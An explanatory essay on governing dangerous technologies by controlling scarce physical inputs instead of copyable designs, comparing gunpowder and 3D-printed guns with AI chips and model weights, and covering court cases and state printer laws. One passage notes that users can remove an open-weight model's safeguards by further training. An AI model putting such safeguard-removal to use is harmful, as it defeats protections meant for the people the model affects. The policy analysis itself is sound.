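# Controlling Scarce Inputs Instead of Copyable Designs: Gunpowder, 3D-Printed Guns and AI Chips

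## Lipson's proposal and the terms needed to judge it

A government that wants to limit a dangerous product can control the information that tells people how to make it, or the physical things they need to make or use it. The information is a *design*, such as a file that describes the parts of a gun or an algorithm for training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The physical things are *inputs*, such as gunpowder or computer chips. Copying a design costs almost nothing, and the copy can reach another continent in seconds, whereas an input has to be produced and physically transported. People who expect control of a design to fail have therefore often proposed controlling an input instead.

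In February 2013 Hod Lipson, an engineer at Cornell University and an early figure in 3D printing, proposed controlling gunpowder instead of the designs for 3D-printed guns. Many proposals for governing AI now apply the same reasoning to chips, because nobody can take back a published algorithm. Whether this works depends a good deal on the goal. Controlling an input might achieve everything that controlling the design would have achieved (full replacement), or it might only postpone the harm (delay) or cap how much of it people can do (a scale limit). An input that can't provide full replacement may still be worth controlling for delay or a scale limit.

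### What Lipson said and what he left open

In early 2013, US politicians were debating bans on AR-15 rifles and high-capacity magazines. Defense Distributed had already shown that a 3D printer could make both, at least in part. Lipson told the Washington Post that such restrictions would be hard to enforce when "anybody can make anything". He considered having printer manufacturers block certain shapes, but recognized that people with enough skill could build their own printers. In an interview with Wired, parts of which TheBlaze reprinted in *Engineer*, he pointed instead to gunpowder, which he called the "unifying material everybody would need" and a good target for regulation "if people choose to regulate it".

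A gun can be plastic or steel and almost any shape, but it fires a cartridge that contains gunpowder. A *chokepoint* is an input that every route to a product needs and whose supply someone can restrict. Lipson asserted only that gunpowder meets the first condition, and he was much less encouraging about the second. *The next front in the gun control debate* (2013), a Fox News op-ed he wrote with Melba Kurman, his co-author on a book about 3D printing, concedes that gunpowder is "not difficult to make at home".

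In the op-ed, Lipson and Kurman based their case on detection. A plastic gun passes through a metal detector, and it need not look like a gun. They thought that as chemical sensors improved, powder might become easier to detect, and so to control, than the mechanical parts. Their precedent was counterfeit money. The US Secret Service estimated that computers and laser printers accounted for fewer than one per cent of fake banknotes before 1995, and for about half of those that agents confiscated in 2000. If home gunmaking went the same way, tougher enforcement in shops would miss much of it. But detecting powder in somebody's bag does not make powder hard to get. Proposals to control AI chips rely mostly on the chips being scarce, and Lipson never claimed that powder was scarce.

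Lipson told Wired that he was trying to avoid the question of whether there should be gun control. The op-ed goes a little further and recommends some mix of "realistic gun control regulations" and investment in detection, but it sets out no specific scheme. "Legal limitations" on powder could mean a licence, a cap on purchases, a register of buyers or an outright ban, and Lipson and Kurman did not choose among them.

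Lipson and Kurman allowed that criminals might print weapons in disguised shapes, but they worried more that hobbyists and "enthusiastic kids" would make shoddy guns and injure themselves trying them out. Lipson did not present powder control as a way to disarm criminals, who in his words "have other channels to get guns". It is therefore a bit unfair to object that a determined criminal would get round a powder law. A modest obstacle might be enough for the hobbyists and kids he was mostly talking about, though controlling powder is a roundabout way to prevent accidents with shoddy plastic guns.

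Two legal scholars, Deven Desai and Gerard Magliocca, proposed a similar idea later that year in an article quoted by Blackman (2013), in *Desai & Magliocca on 3D Printing and Guns*. They wrote that if reliable guns turned out to need a particular plastic or metal, the law could restrict purchases of it. If a common material would do, sellers could alert the police to unusually large orders. They acknowledged that neither step would stop people making guns at home, but said it would make it harder to make them, "or make many of them". In effect, these steps would delay production and limit its scale. They also pointed to ammunition, because even if a printer could produce bullets, making the gunpowder "is another matter". They and Lipson disagree about how hard powder is to make. Blackman, also a legal scholar, thought powder control unworkable for another reason: many Americans load their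 own cartridges with powder from a shop.

### How a printed gun comes about

A printed gun starts as a computer-aided design file that someone publishes and other people download. A second program divides the design into thin horizontal layers, and the printer builds each part from melted plastic, layer by layer. Hobbyists make figurines the same way, and an entry-level printer can cost as little as $250, according to *Printing Violence* (2025), by the gun-control group Everytown. Defense Distributed published the first gun printed almost entirely from plastic, the Liberator, later in 2013. Scientific American's *Print, Aim and Shoot* counted 15 printed parts; the only metal was the firing pin and a piece of steel included to comply with a US law against undetectable guns. The Liberator fired one shot at a time, broke after a few, and used standard handgun ammunition, which was not printed.

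Most later designs use more metal. Researchers distinguish fully printed guns from hybrids, which add non-printed parts for strength and reliability, and from "parts-kit completions", which combine a printed frame with factory-made gun parts. Everytown says the last type is the most common in the United States. In *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026), a reporter for the magazine Reason describes putting one together in a little over half an hour, with an expert beside him and metal parts bought online. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, sees designers moving away from regulated components, though its *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026) places printed guns on the periphery of the illicit arms trade. All of these guns use ammunition. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, a study of media and police reports, defines a printed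 firearm as an object "intended to be capable of discharging ammunition".

### How an AI model comes about

The models behind systems such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a *weight*, and the model's response to a question depends on these weights. Developers set the weights by *training* the model rather than by hand. They gather an immense collection of text, pictures or other data and write a training algorithm, which is a procedure for adjusting the weights. When the model produces an output for an example, the algorithm calculates how the weights contributed to the error and changes each one slightly to reduce it. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode a great deal about language and the world.

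All that adjusting is arithmetic, and at this scale it needs specialised chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. A further stage, which refines the model for particular uses, needs less computing power, usually called *compute*, but more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including compute, data and specialist staff.

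When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called *inference*, and anyone with the file and enough chips can do it. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access, while others publish it as an *open-weight model*. Training and inference both require chips. Inference takes far less computation per answer than training took in total, but it recurs with every use, and the amount has been growing. Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps also take chip time.

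### Two units for compute

Researchers measure training in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, a figure from the safety report that the law blog Inside Privacy relays in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In rough terms,

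total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations on its own. A hundred thousand such chips would need less than 12 days at full speed, or about 29 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The formula also shows that a developer limited to fewer chips can compensate by running them for longer or closer to their rated speed.

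FLOP measure the amount of computation done, while H100-equivalents (H100e) measure the capacity of the machines. The H100, made by the US company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, so the research group Epoch AI used it as the reference in *AI Chip Sales*. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides that chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (a low-precision kind of arithmetic now common in AI) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e.

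The measure is imperfect because chips in use can fall short of their specified peak rates. The sales estimates are also uncertain, typically by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they include chips that have reached a buyer but are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e when the database opened, and sales in every quarter since then have added to it.

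### The two chains side by side

| | Printed gun | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Files describing the parts | Training algorithm |
| What making it takes | A printer, plastic, usually some metal parts | Data, skilled staff, a very large number of chips for weeks or months |
| Finished product | A physical gun | A file of weights |
| Making one more | Print and assemble again | Copy the file |
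| What using it takes | Ammunition | Chips, usually far fewer than for training |

The chains are largely similar until the finished product. A gun file is only a design. Each person who downloads it still has to print the parts, find the metal and buy or make ammunition, so a restriction on any of those inputs may work against each new gun. Weights are different because they are a finished product that can be copied. A developer trains the model once, and if the developer publishes the file or a thief takes it, anyone who gets a copy needs none of the chips used for training.

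Controls on training chips therefore have to work before the model's weights get out. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both warn that developers cannot recall open weights after release, and that users can get past the safeguards by training the model a little further. Once the weights are out, the only chips left to control are those needed for inference, and controlling them restricts use less if the model can run on only a few chips.

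A model's abilities can also spread without anyone copying its file. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly push the best models further, but it can carry their abilities to people who could never have paid for the original training. Guns offer no real parallel, because firing a gun does not produce another one.

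Powder also differs from training chips in when it is needed. People need powder to shoot a printed gun, not to make one, so the nearest equivalent in AI is the compute for inference, and even that comparison is loose. Each shot uses up its powder, so an owner who can't get more has a fixed number of shots left. A chip can be reused and generally lasts for several years, which makes it more like the printer. If chip sales to a country stopped, its existing data centres could keep training and running models at their present capacity until the hardware wore out.

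## The argument for controlling an input instead of a design

Lipson's suggestion about gunpowder and the proposals to control AI chips have the same argument behind them. It has five premises:

1. Nobody can contain the design at an acceptable cost.
2. The product needs the input. Nothing else will do instead, and people can't easily make the input at home.
3. Somebody can hold the supply, because few firms make the input and inspectors can see and count it.
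4. The harm takes much more of the input than leaks past the controls or already sits in private hands.
5. Lawful users can bear the burden.

The conclusion is that controlling the input achieves what people wanted to achieve by controlling the design. Lipson himself did not hold all five premises. He and Kurman conceded that people can make gunpowder at home, which counts against premise 2.

Premise 1 gives the reason for wanting the control, premises 2, 3 and 4 are about whether it works, and premise 5 is about whether it is worth the trouble. For AI, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give conditions close to premises 2, 3 and 4 in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They expect control of compute to work better when a given ability takes a lot of compute, when each unit of compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They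 also think long-run trends are slowly weakening all three conditions.

### What goes wrong without each premise

Suppose the plans for a jammer that silences ambulance radios are online, but the jammer works only with a crystal that a single factory makes. If all five premises hold, a government that polices the factory's sales puts an end to these jammers. We can test the argument by changing one fact at a time.

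If one company kept the plans in a safe instead of their being online, and only six engineers had read them, premise 1 would be false. Controlling the crystals would still work, but the government would have no reason to do it, because guarding a safe costs much less than tracking every crystal.

Premise 2 fails if a part from a discarded microwave oven works as well as the crystal, or if people can grow the crystal in a jar at home. In either case, people will keep building jammers even if the factory's sales records are perfect.

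The crystal might instead be indispensable but wash up on beaches in forty countries and look like gravel. Premise 3 would then fail, because there would be no factory to watch and no customs officer could identify the crystal.

Premise 4 depends on what the culprits are trying to do. Suppose there are 20,000 crystals in old radios in people's attics, and each jammer needs one. A gang that wants a single jammer can get around the control by searching an attic. An army that wants half a million jammers, to silence a whole country, could get at most 4% of its crystals this way, so the old radios hardly weaken the control against it.

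Finally, without premise 5, the control can work and still be a bad idea. If hospital scanners also need the crystal, stopping sales gets rid of the jammers, but hospitals also can't replace their scanners when they wear out.

Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is mostly about the share of the supply that somebody controls, while premise 4 is about the absolute amount outside that control. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute, which works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and the models people can train below the limit stay harmless. Barnett warns that enough untracked chips could undermine the ban even if most of the world's chips remain easy to track. Roughly one per cent could be enough. One per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵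 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Running at 40 per cent of that speed, 150,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 days. Their owner would still have to get them all working together, but a government that held 99 per cent of the chips could not assume it was safe.

AI chips seem to satisfy premise 5 better than most inputs do. Sastry and colleagues estimated that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. They also estimated that renting enough compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would cost about $100 million, which rules out consumers, university labs and start-ups. Rules for training runs of that size would directly affect only large companies, whereas powder has many ordinary buyers, including the people Blackman mentioned who load their own cartridges. But Sastry and colleagues also worry that monitoring could expose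 private information, and that central control over computing could entrench whoever holds it.

### Why a physical input is easier to withhold

Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else, and *excludable* if its holder can keep other people from using it. Bread is both, but a published gun file is neither, since the thousandth person to download it takes nothing away from the first, and removing the original leaves the copies available. Sastry and colleagues note that this difficulty is known as the "copy problem".

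A secret design is an intermediate case. Its owner can exclude people for as long as the secret lasts, but the design is still not rival, so a single leak can supply the whole world. Stealing a chip, by contrast, gives the thief only one chip and leaves the owner with one fewer. A chip's holder can also refuse to run other people's work on it, and a chip busy with one job can't do another. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) calls compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable, partly because of these properties.

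Still, a good can be rival and excludable without satisfying premise 3. Any baker can refuse to sell a loaf, but a country has too many bakers for anyone to cut off its bread by watching a few.

### Chokepoints, bottlenecks and gatekeepers

The word "chokepoint" traditionally meant a narrow passage for ships. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* lists the Strait of Hormuz and the Suez Canal as examples. In production, an input is a chokepoint when every route to the product needs it (premise 2) and someone can restrict its supply (premise 3). The controller can be one firm or government, or several acting together. An input is a chokepoint only for a particular product, controller and period. The crystal might be a chokepoint for jammers but not for radios, and it might stop being one next year.

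Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, use a similar definition for pressure between states. The controlling country needs a dominant share of the input, and the target must find it hard to get the input elsewhere. They stress that control of 95 per cent gives far more power than control of 85 per cent. Losing an 85 per cent supplier leaves the target with 15 per cent of the old supply, while losing a 95 per cent supplier leaves it with 5 per cent, a third as much. "Few makers" in premise 3 therefore has to mean few makers *outside* the controller's reach, because three factories under one government are easier to control than two under rival governments.

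A country's dominant share of an input may not last. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the AI supply chain back to its minerals and finds that one country produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal that occurs in traces in aluminium ores nearly everywhere. That country dominates because it built the processing plants, and other countries could build their own. Doing so would take time and money, but control based on processing plants is much less secure than control based on where a mineral is found.

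A *bottleneck* is an input that is scarce but that nobody controls. Skilled AI researchers are a plausible example, because a shortage of them can slow a lab down but no one can cut off the supply. Economists often use the word more broadly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies it to any input whose shortage could hold back AI research, including compute. A chokepoint, by contrast, need not be scarce until somebody restricts it. Gunpowder is sold in shops today and its supply limits nobody's shooting, but it would still be a chokepoint if premises 2 and 3 were true of it.

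A *gatekeeper* is a person or firm that the law makes responsible for enforcing a rule. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) discusses the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, a problem that includes the responsibility of accountants and lawyers for their clients' frauds. A shop that must refuse powder to unlicensed buyers would be a gatekeeper, and so would a company that rents out chips and must check who its customers are. Gatekeepers are much more useful at a chokepoint, because if a thousand sellers offer the input and only some of them have to check, a refused customer can buy from one that doesn't.

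### Two rules for how inputs combine

Premise 2 requires that the product "needs" the input, but a product can need an input in quite different ways. For guns, a reasonable approximation is that guns and ammunition work only in *fixed proportions*. Suppose for simplicity that each printed gun is good for one shot. Then

output (shots) = min(guns, rounds),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. With 100 guns and 40 rounds, people can fire 40 shots, and 60 guns are useless. Printing another 900 guns changes nothing. With no powder there are no rounds, and so no shots, however good the gun files become. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) applies the same logic to factories that lose a supplier when a shipping route closes: if two inputs work only together, a factory short of one can't make do with more of the other.

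The rule also implies that controlling powder prevents no shots until rounds become scarcer than guns (premise 4). If there are 100 guns and 1,000 rounds, and the government removes 900 of the rounds, people can still fire 100 shots. Each further round it removes prevents one shot.

Training an AI model follows something closer to a *product rule*:

output (effective compute) = efficiency × compute.

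Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) expresses effective compute as algorithm quality multiplied by the quantity of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" to mean the research work that physical compute can supply at the current level of efficiency.

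Give a developer an efficiency of 1 and 100 units of compute, and effective compute is 100. A control that cuts compute tenfold leaves 1 × 10 = 10. If better algorithms then raise efficiency tenfold, the developer is back to 10 × 10 = 100, with no more chips than before. Compute is still necessary in the strict sense, since ten times nothing is nothing. But a partial cut lasts only until the algorithms catch up, and the time that takes is

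years of delay = log(size of the cut) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency).

A tenfold cut delays the developer by about 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and by less than seven months if it improves sixtyfold a year. These rates are the lowest and highest estimates that Barnett cites. The formula assumes that the developer gets no more chips in the meantime and keeps up with the best algorithms.

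The cut still leaves the developer behind its rivals. A rival that kept all 100 units of compute and adopted the same algorithms now has 10 × 100 = 1,000, so the restricted developer has recovered its old abilities but is still ten times behind. For Heim and colleagues, how far better algorithms undermine control of compute depends largely on whether a government is concerned with a developer's absolute abilities or its position relative to others. A government that wants to stay ahead of a competitor may be satisfied with a tenfold gap, but one that fears a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, only delays it.

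### How easily one input replaces another

The two rules correspond to different values of the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily producers can make up for less of one input by using more of another. Economists estimate it from how producers react to prices. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to staff, and a firm then uses 2 per cent more compute per employee, the elasticity is two. Fixed proportions have an elasticity of zero, because nothing makes up for a missing round. The product rule has an elasticity of one, so a producer can make up for any shortage of an input but not for its complete absence. If the elasticity is above one, a producer can still make something without the input.

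The size of the number matters a great deal. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, calculate what a small country loses when a powerful one cuts off some of its inputs. Leaving out a term for returns to scale, their result for elasticities above one is

share of output left = (1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1)),

where s is the share of the country's spending that went on the lost inputs and σ is the elasticity. Suppose the lost inputs took a tenth of spending. With an elasticity of 5 the country keeps 97 per cent of its output. At 1.5 it keeps 81 per cent, at 1.1 only 35 per cent, and as the elasticity approaches one the remainder falls towards nothing.

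An input can be cheap and still give its controller great power. Akimitsu argues that because each of the minerals and components behind AI is a small part of the final cost, a higher price barely matters, and the real threat is losing the supply. Much the same should apply to gunpowder. A tax would hardly deter somebody who wants ten rounds, but a ban that worked would stop them. Lipson and Kurman did not specify what kind of "legal limitations" they had in mind, although the effect would depend mostly on the kind chosen.

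A cut in AI chips could also slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency, because, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out, labs use a large part of their compute to run experiments. The size of the slowdown depends on whether researchers can make up for missing compute by thinking harder and choosing their experiments better. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they counted research compute directly, which would mean that researchers can replace chips quite easily. But the estimate fell to about zero when they counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model a lab could run, which would mean that extra researchers could not make up for missing compute.

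The question is open, because the two estimates disagree about as widely as estimates from the same data could, and the data are thin. There are only 27 observations, and the data rely on the assumption that every lab in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training.

Even if the lower estimate is right, a developer that is short of chips can download whatever better-supplied labs publish instead of discovering everything itself. This weakens the overall argument. Premise 1 holds that nobody can contain the design, and for AI the design includes the training algorithm. If algorithms spread freely, everyone who gets them can do more with each chip, including developers whose chips a government has restricted. Premise 1 doesn't cause this problem when proportions are fixed, because a better gun file doesn't reduce the powder that a cartridge needs.

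### Full replacement, delay and scale limit

Full replacement, delay and a scale limit differ in what they need from each premise:

| Premise | Full replacement | Delay | Scale limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design can't be contained | The reason for replacing design control | Not needed; a government can use both controls | Not needed; a government can use both controls |
| 2. Input is necessary | Indefinitely | Until a substitute or a better method arrives | For large amounts; a little home production does no great damage |
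| 3. Supply can be held | Almost completely, and indefinitely | For the length of the delay | For most of the supply |
| 4. Harm needs more than leaks | Even for the smallest harm of concern | For the length of the delay | Only for large-scale harm |
| 5. Lawful users can bear it | Permanently | For a while | At the level of the cap |

Full replacement is hard because a murder can take just one round, so a powder law would have to keep practically every round away from practically every would-be murderer. It is even harder under the product rule, because the amount of compute that counts as "enough" keeps falling.

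Delaying a technology is easier than preventing it, but the value of a delay depends on how people use the time. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may influence "not whether but when" people get certain abilities, and that society would have to use the interval to prepare. The targets of the controls can prepare too, and may start before the controls take effect. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, countries that expect to lose an input shift production home in advance. Russia did something similar in finance when it developed its own payment system after the sanctions that followed its invasion of Crimea in 2014. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much broader sanctions after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Barnett also worries that states might stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming.

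Limiting the supply of an input helps only where the harm grows with the amount used. A cap of 50 rounds a year would hinder somebody planning to fire thousands, but not somebody planning to fire one. Similarly, a fixed number of chips can run only so many copies of an AI model at a time, which helps if the danger is millions of fraudulent phone calls. The limit helps much less if a model can design a new pathogen, because one design is enough and other people can copy it. Sastry and colleagues give pathogen design as their example of a risk out of proportion to the scale of use.

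Delay does not depend on premise 1, so a government can pursue it by controlling both the input and the design. The plan that Barnett analyses tracks chips and bans large training runs, but it also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. On this view, controlling chips can't fully replace controlling the design, and governments would have to hold back at least the algorithms that nobody has discovered yet.

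## Whether a copyable design can be controlled

Premise 1 is that nobody can contain the design at an acceptable cost. US officials have been trying to contain files for 3D-printed guns since 2013, which makes guns a long test of this premise.

### The Defense Distributed case

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, test-fired the Liberator and posted its files on the website of his company, Defense Distributed. People downloaded them at least 100,000 times in two days, according to *Ghost Guns* (2019), an American Library Association history of the dispute. The State Department then ordered Wilson to take the files down, under rules that require a licence to export weapons or technical data about them. He complied but could not take back the copies people had already downloaded. He could also still distribute the files inside the United States by other means, because the export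 rules apply only to sending data abroad.

Wilson asked the department for permission to publish, and it refused. In 2015 he sued, arguing among other things that the order censored his speech in advance. He lost the early rulings, including an appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In April 2018 the department was still asking the trial court to dismiss his case, but in June it offered him nearly everything he wanted, including permission to publish from 1 August and $40,000 towards his legal fees. A group of state attorneys general sued to stop this, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked online publication again.

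Since November 2018, New Jersey has made it a crime to distribute files that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a licensed or registered manufacturer. Defense Distributed changed how it distributed its files, according to Judge Krause (2026) in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. For a few months in 2018, it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In 2020 it put them back online, and it now screens out people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence and anyone outside the United States.

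The company also challenged the New Jersey law, and courts in two states spent years disagreeing about which of them should hear the case. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against the company unanimously but on narrow grounds (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The company's complaint had so little detail about what the files contain and how people use them that the court could not tell whether the constitutional right to free speech applied. A lower court had invited the company to add that detail, but the company declined. So after 13 years no appeals court has decided whether gun files are protected speech.

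Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case. According to the court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the court requested a response and the state filed one on 25 November. By early December the court had not announced whether it would hear the case. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) reports that the company won a different lawsuit in August, with a ruling that stops the federal firearms agency from enforcing parts of its rule on untraceable "ghost guns" against it. That ruling is about gun parts and does not change the law on files.

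If the aim was to keep the Liberator's design out of circulation, the State Department had failed by the second day. The company's lawyers now say its files have been downloaded millions of times, though most of the people who downloaded them probably never printed anything. Because of the restrictions, the company now checks its visitors, and a curious teenager in New Jersey has to look a little further for the files. That small obstacle might matter for the hobbyists and "enthusiastic kids" whom Lipson and Kurman worried about, but it would not delay anyone who was seriously looking. *Ghost Guns* concludes that governments might do better to regulate ammunition and gun ownership, which is close to Lipson's original position.

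### State laws on files and printers

Several states passed new laws in 2026, and they differ in whether they deal with the file, the act of printing or the printer.

Washington State's governor signed a law on gun design files on 24 March. The law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (2026), defines "digital firearm manufacturing code" to include design files that can program a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine to make a gun. Only certain federal licensees may share or possess such files, and a first offence brings a $500 civil penalty, according to *Washington HB 2320*, a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

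A Colorado bill, as introduced, would similarly have made it a crime to possess gun files with intent to make a prohibited item or to distribute the files. The sponsors removed the provisions on files after Governor Jared Polis threatened a veto, Nick Coltrain reported in the Denver Post. The law Polis signed in May bans making guns and certain components with printers or milling machines. It took effect on 1 July.

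New York's budget, which became law on 27 May, creates crimes for printing guns and requires printers sold in the state to carry blocking software. *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, a law review article, explains that the software is to compare each design with a database of known gun parts and block anything sufficiently similar. The budget also funds an expert panel.

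California's printer law dates from 26 September, but it may never restrict any sales. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the ban on selling printers without blocking technology depends on ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishing a standard for that technology. The state will check for one every quarter from July 2027 and may stop checking if there is none by July 2029. If ASTM publishes one, the state has 24 months to write its own rules, so a standard published just before the deadline could mean no rules until mid-2031. Earlier, much stricter versions of the bill included a state list of approved printers, a ban on selling others from 2029, and a crime of disabling the blocking software in order to make guns, but legislators removed all three. California already allows civil lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute gun files.

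Requiring 3D printers to block gun parts combines control of inputs with control of designs. The state regulates a physical input, the printer, to stop people using a design, and it makes the printer's manufacturer responsible for enforcement. Michael Weinberg, who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, argued in early 2026 that this cannot work.

His first reason is that a file describes a part's shape but not its purpose. The switch for a gun's safety catch looks a lot like a switch for a door, and no software could reliably tell them apart when he wrote. A printer could instead check each file against a list of known gun parts. The method that takes the least computing is to compare *hashes*, short fingerprints that a program computes from each file. But if someone adds a shallow groove that does nothing, the part works as before and its file has a new hash, so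 the printer would print it. Weinberg thinks that comparing the shapes themselves is just as fragile. New York's "sufficiently similar" test could be set loosely enough to catch the grooved part, but the printer would then refuse more hinges and door switches too.

His second reason would apply even if the detector were perfect. Desktop 3D printers descend from open-source machines, and most run software that their owners can inspect and replace. One update could remove the check, and some people would install it without meaning to evade the check. Ordinary paper printers do block the copying of banknotes, but a few companies make most of those printers and discourage tinkering. Lipson and Kurman chose counterfeit money as their precedent in 2013, but on this point it counts against printer control, because 3D printing lacks a small group of manufacturers who discourage changes to their machines.

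Weinberg also objects that printers lack the processing power to analyse designs. This seems his weakest point, since the check could run on the computer that prepares the file, and TechSpot reported that Washington lawmakers had proposed to allow this. His objection that the software is easy to remove is much harder to answer. Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321*, a separate bill on printers, would accept blocking software only if it defeats even "a user with significant technical skill". If Weinberg is right, no ordinary desktop printer could pass. New York's weaker rule might still stop somebody who buys a printer and never changes its software, but the printer would inspect everything its owner makes.

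### Code as speech

In the United States, controlling a design can also conflict with the First Amendment, which bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". American lawyers say an activity has *coverage* if free speech is at stake, so that the government has to justify restricting it, and *protection* if the government fails to do so. For rules aimed at what code does, courts have used intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and may restrict no more speech than necessary. Other countries have more freedom to control designs, and Japan has a law on online gun-making information.

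The slogan "code is speech" goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley mathematics student who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. The State Department refused to let him publish its source code, the text that programmers read and write. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with Bernstein, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. The court did not rule on *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer translates source code into and runs. It then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the most famous ruling on the subject has no legal force.

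Two US appeals courts have treated code as speech. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. So a government can still win a case over restricting code even if the court accepts that the code is speech.

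In the gun case, Krause reads all three rulings more narrowly than the slogan suggests. In Krause's view, the First Amendment does not cover code that only performs a function, and anyone who invokes it has to show that the use of the code at issue expresses something. Krause adds that judges should consider who is communicating with whom, for what purpose and in what form. Krause borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank is an excellent way to show someone how to do it, but that does not make the robbery speech.

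The best reply comes from Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's request to the Supreme Court. (Blackman is the legal scholar who thought powder control unworkable in 2013.) They argue that Krause considers function too early. In Junger, the court first accepted that the code communicated something, then considered its function when asking whether the government had a good enough reason to regulate it. If courts consider function first, a publisher has to prove that a file is expressive before the state has to justify restricting it. They add that gun files "do not self-execute", because somebody still has to supply a printer, materials and judgement, as with a blueprint.

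The point about stages is serious because the order of the stages determines who has to prove what, and a censor would much prefer Krause's order. The blueprint comparison works well for a design that people can study and alter, but it is less convincing for a file that is ready to print, and the company distributes both.

Model weights are a harder case for the free-speech side. Civil-society groups and academics warned the US government in 2024 that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disagrees. A programmer can read the source code of a small model and see what it does, but even an expert learns nothing from reading billions of weights. People use weights mainly to make a computer run the model, so he classes them with object code. He allows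 some exceptions, since a ban might interfere with people's own right to use a model, as a ban on a video game would, and someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation.

Blackman and Flores do not discuss weights, but their argument about stages can be extended to them. Researchers study weights with software, and publishing the file lets others check their results. On this view the file is covered, and its usefulness as a machine part is considered later, when asking whether a restriction is justified. Rozenshtein answers that most people do not use weights for scientific study. Under Krause's approach, whether the file is covered could depend on whether a developer sends it to a colleague for analysis or offers it to the public to run. No court has settled whether weights are covered.

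Rozenshtein's argument applies only to model weights. He still treats academic papers and human-readable source code as protected by the First Amendment, and these contain the training algorithms, which are the design in the AI case. A US government would therefore probably find it legally easier to restrict a finished model than the knowledge of how to train one.

### Weights that a developer keeps

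When a developer keeps its weights private and sells access, customers send questions and get answers, usually through an *API*, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. This resembles the case of the jammer plans in the company safe, where premise 1 was false because guarding the safe cost so little.

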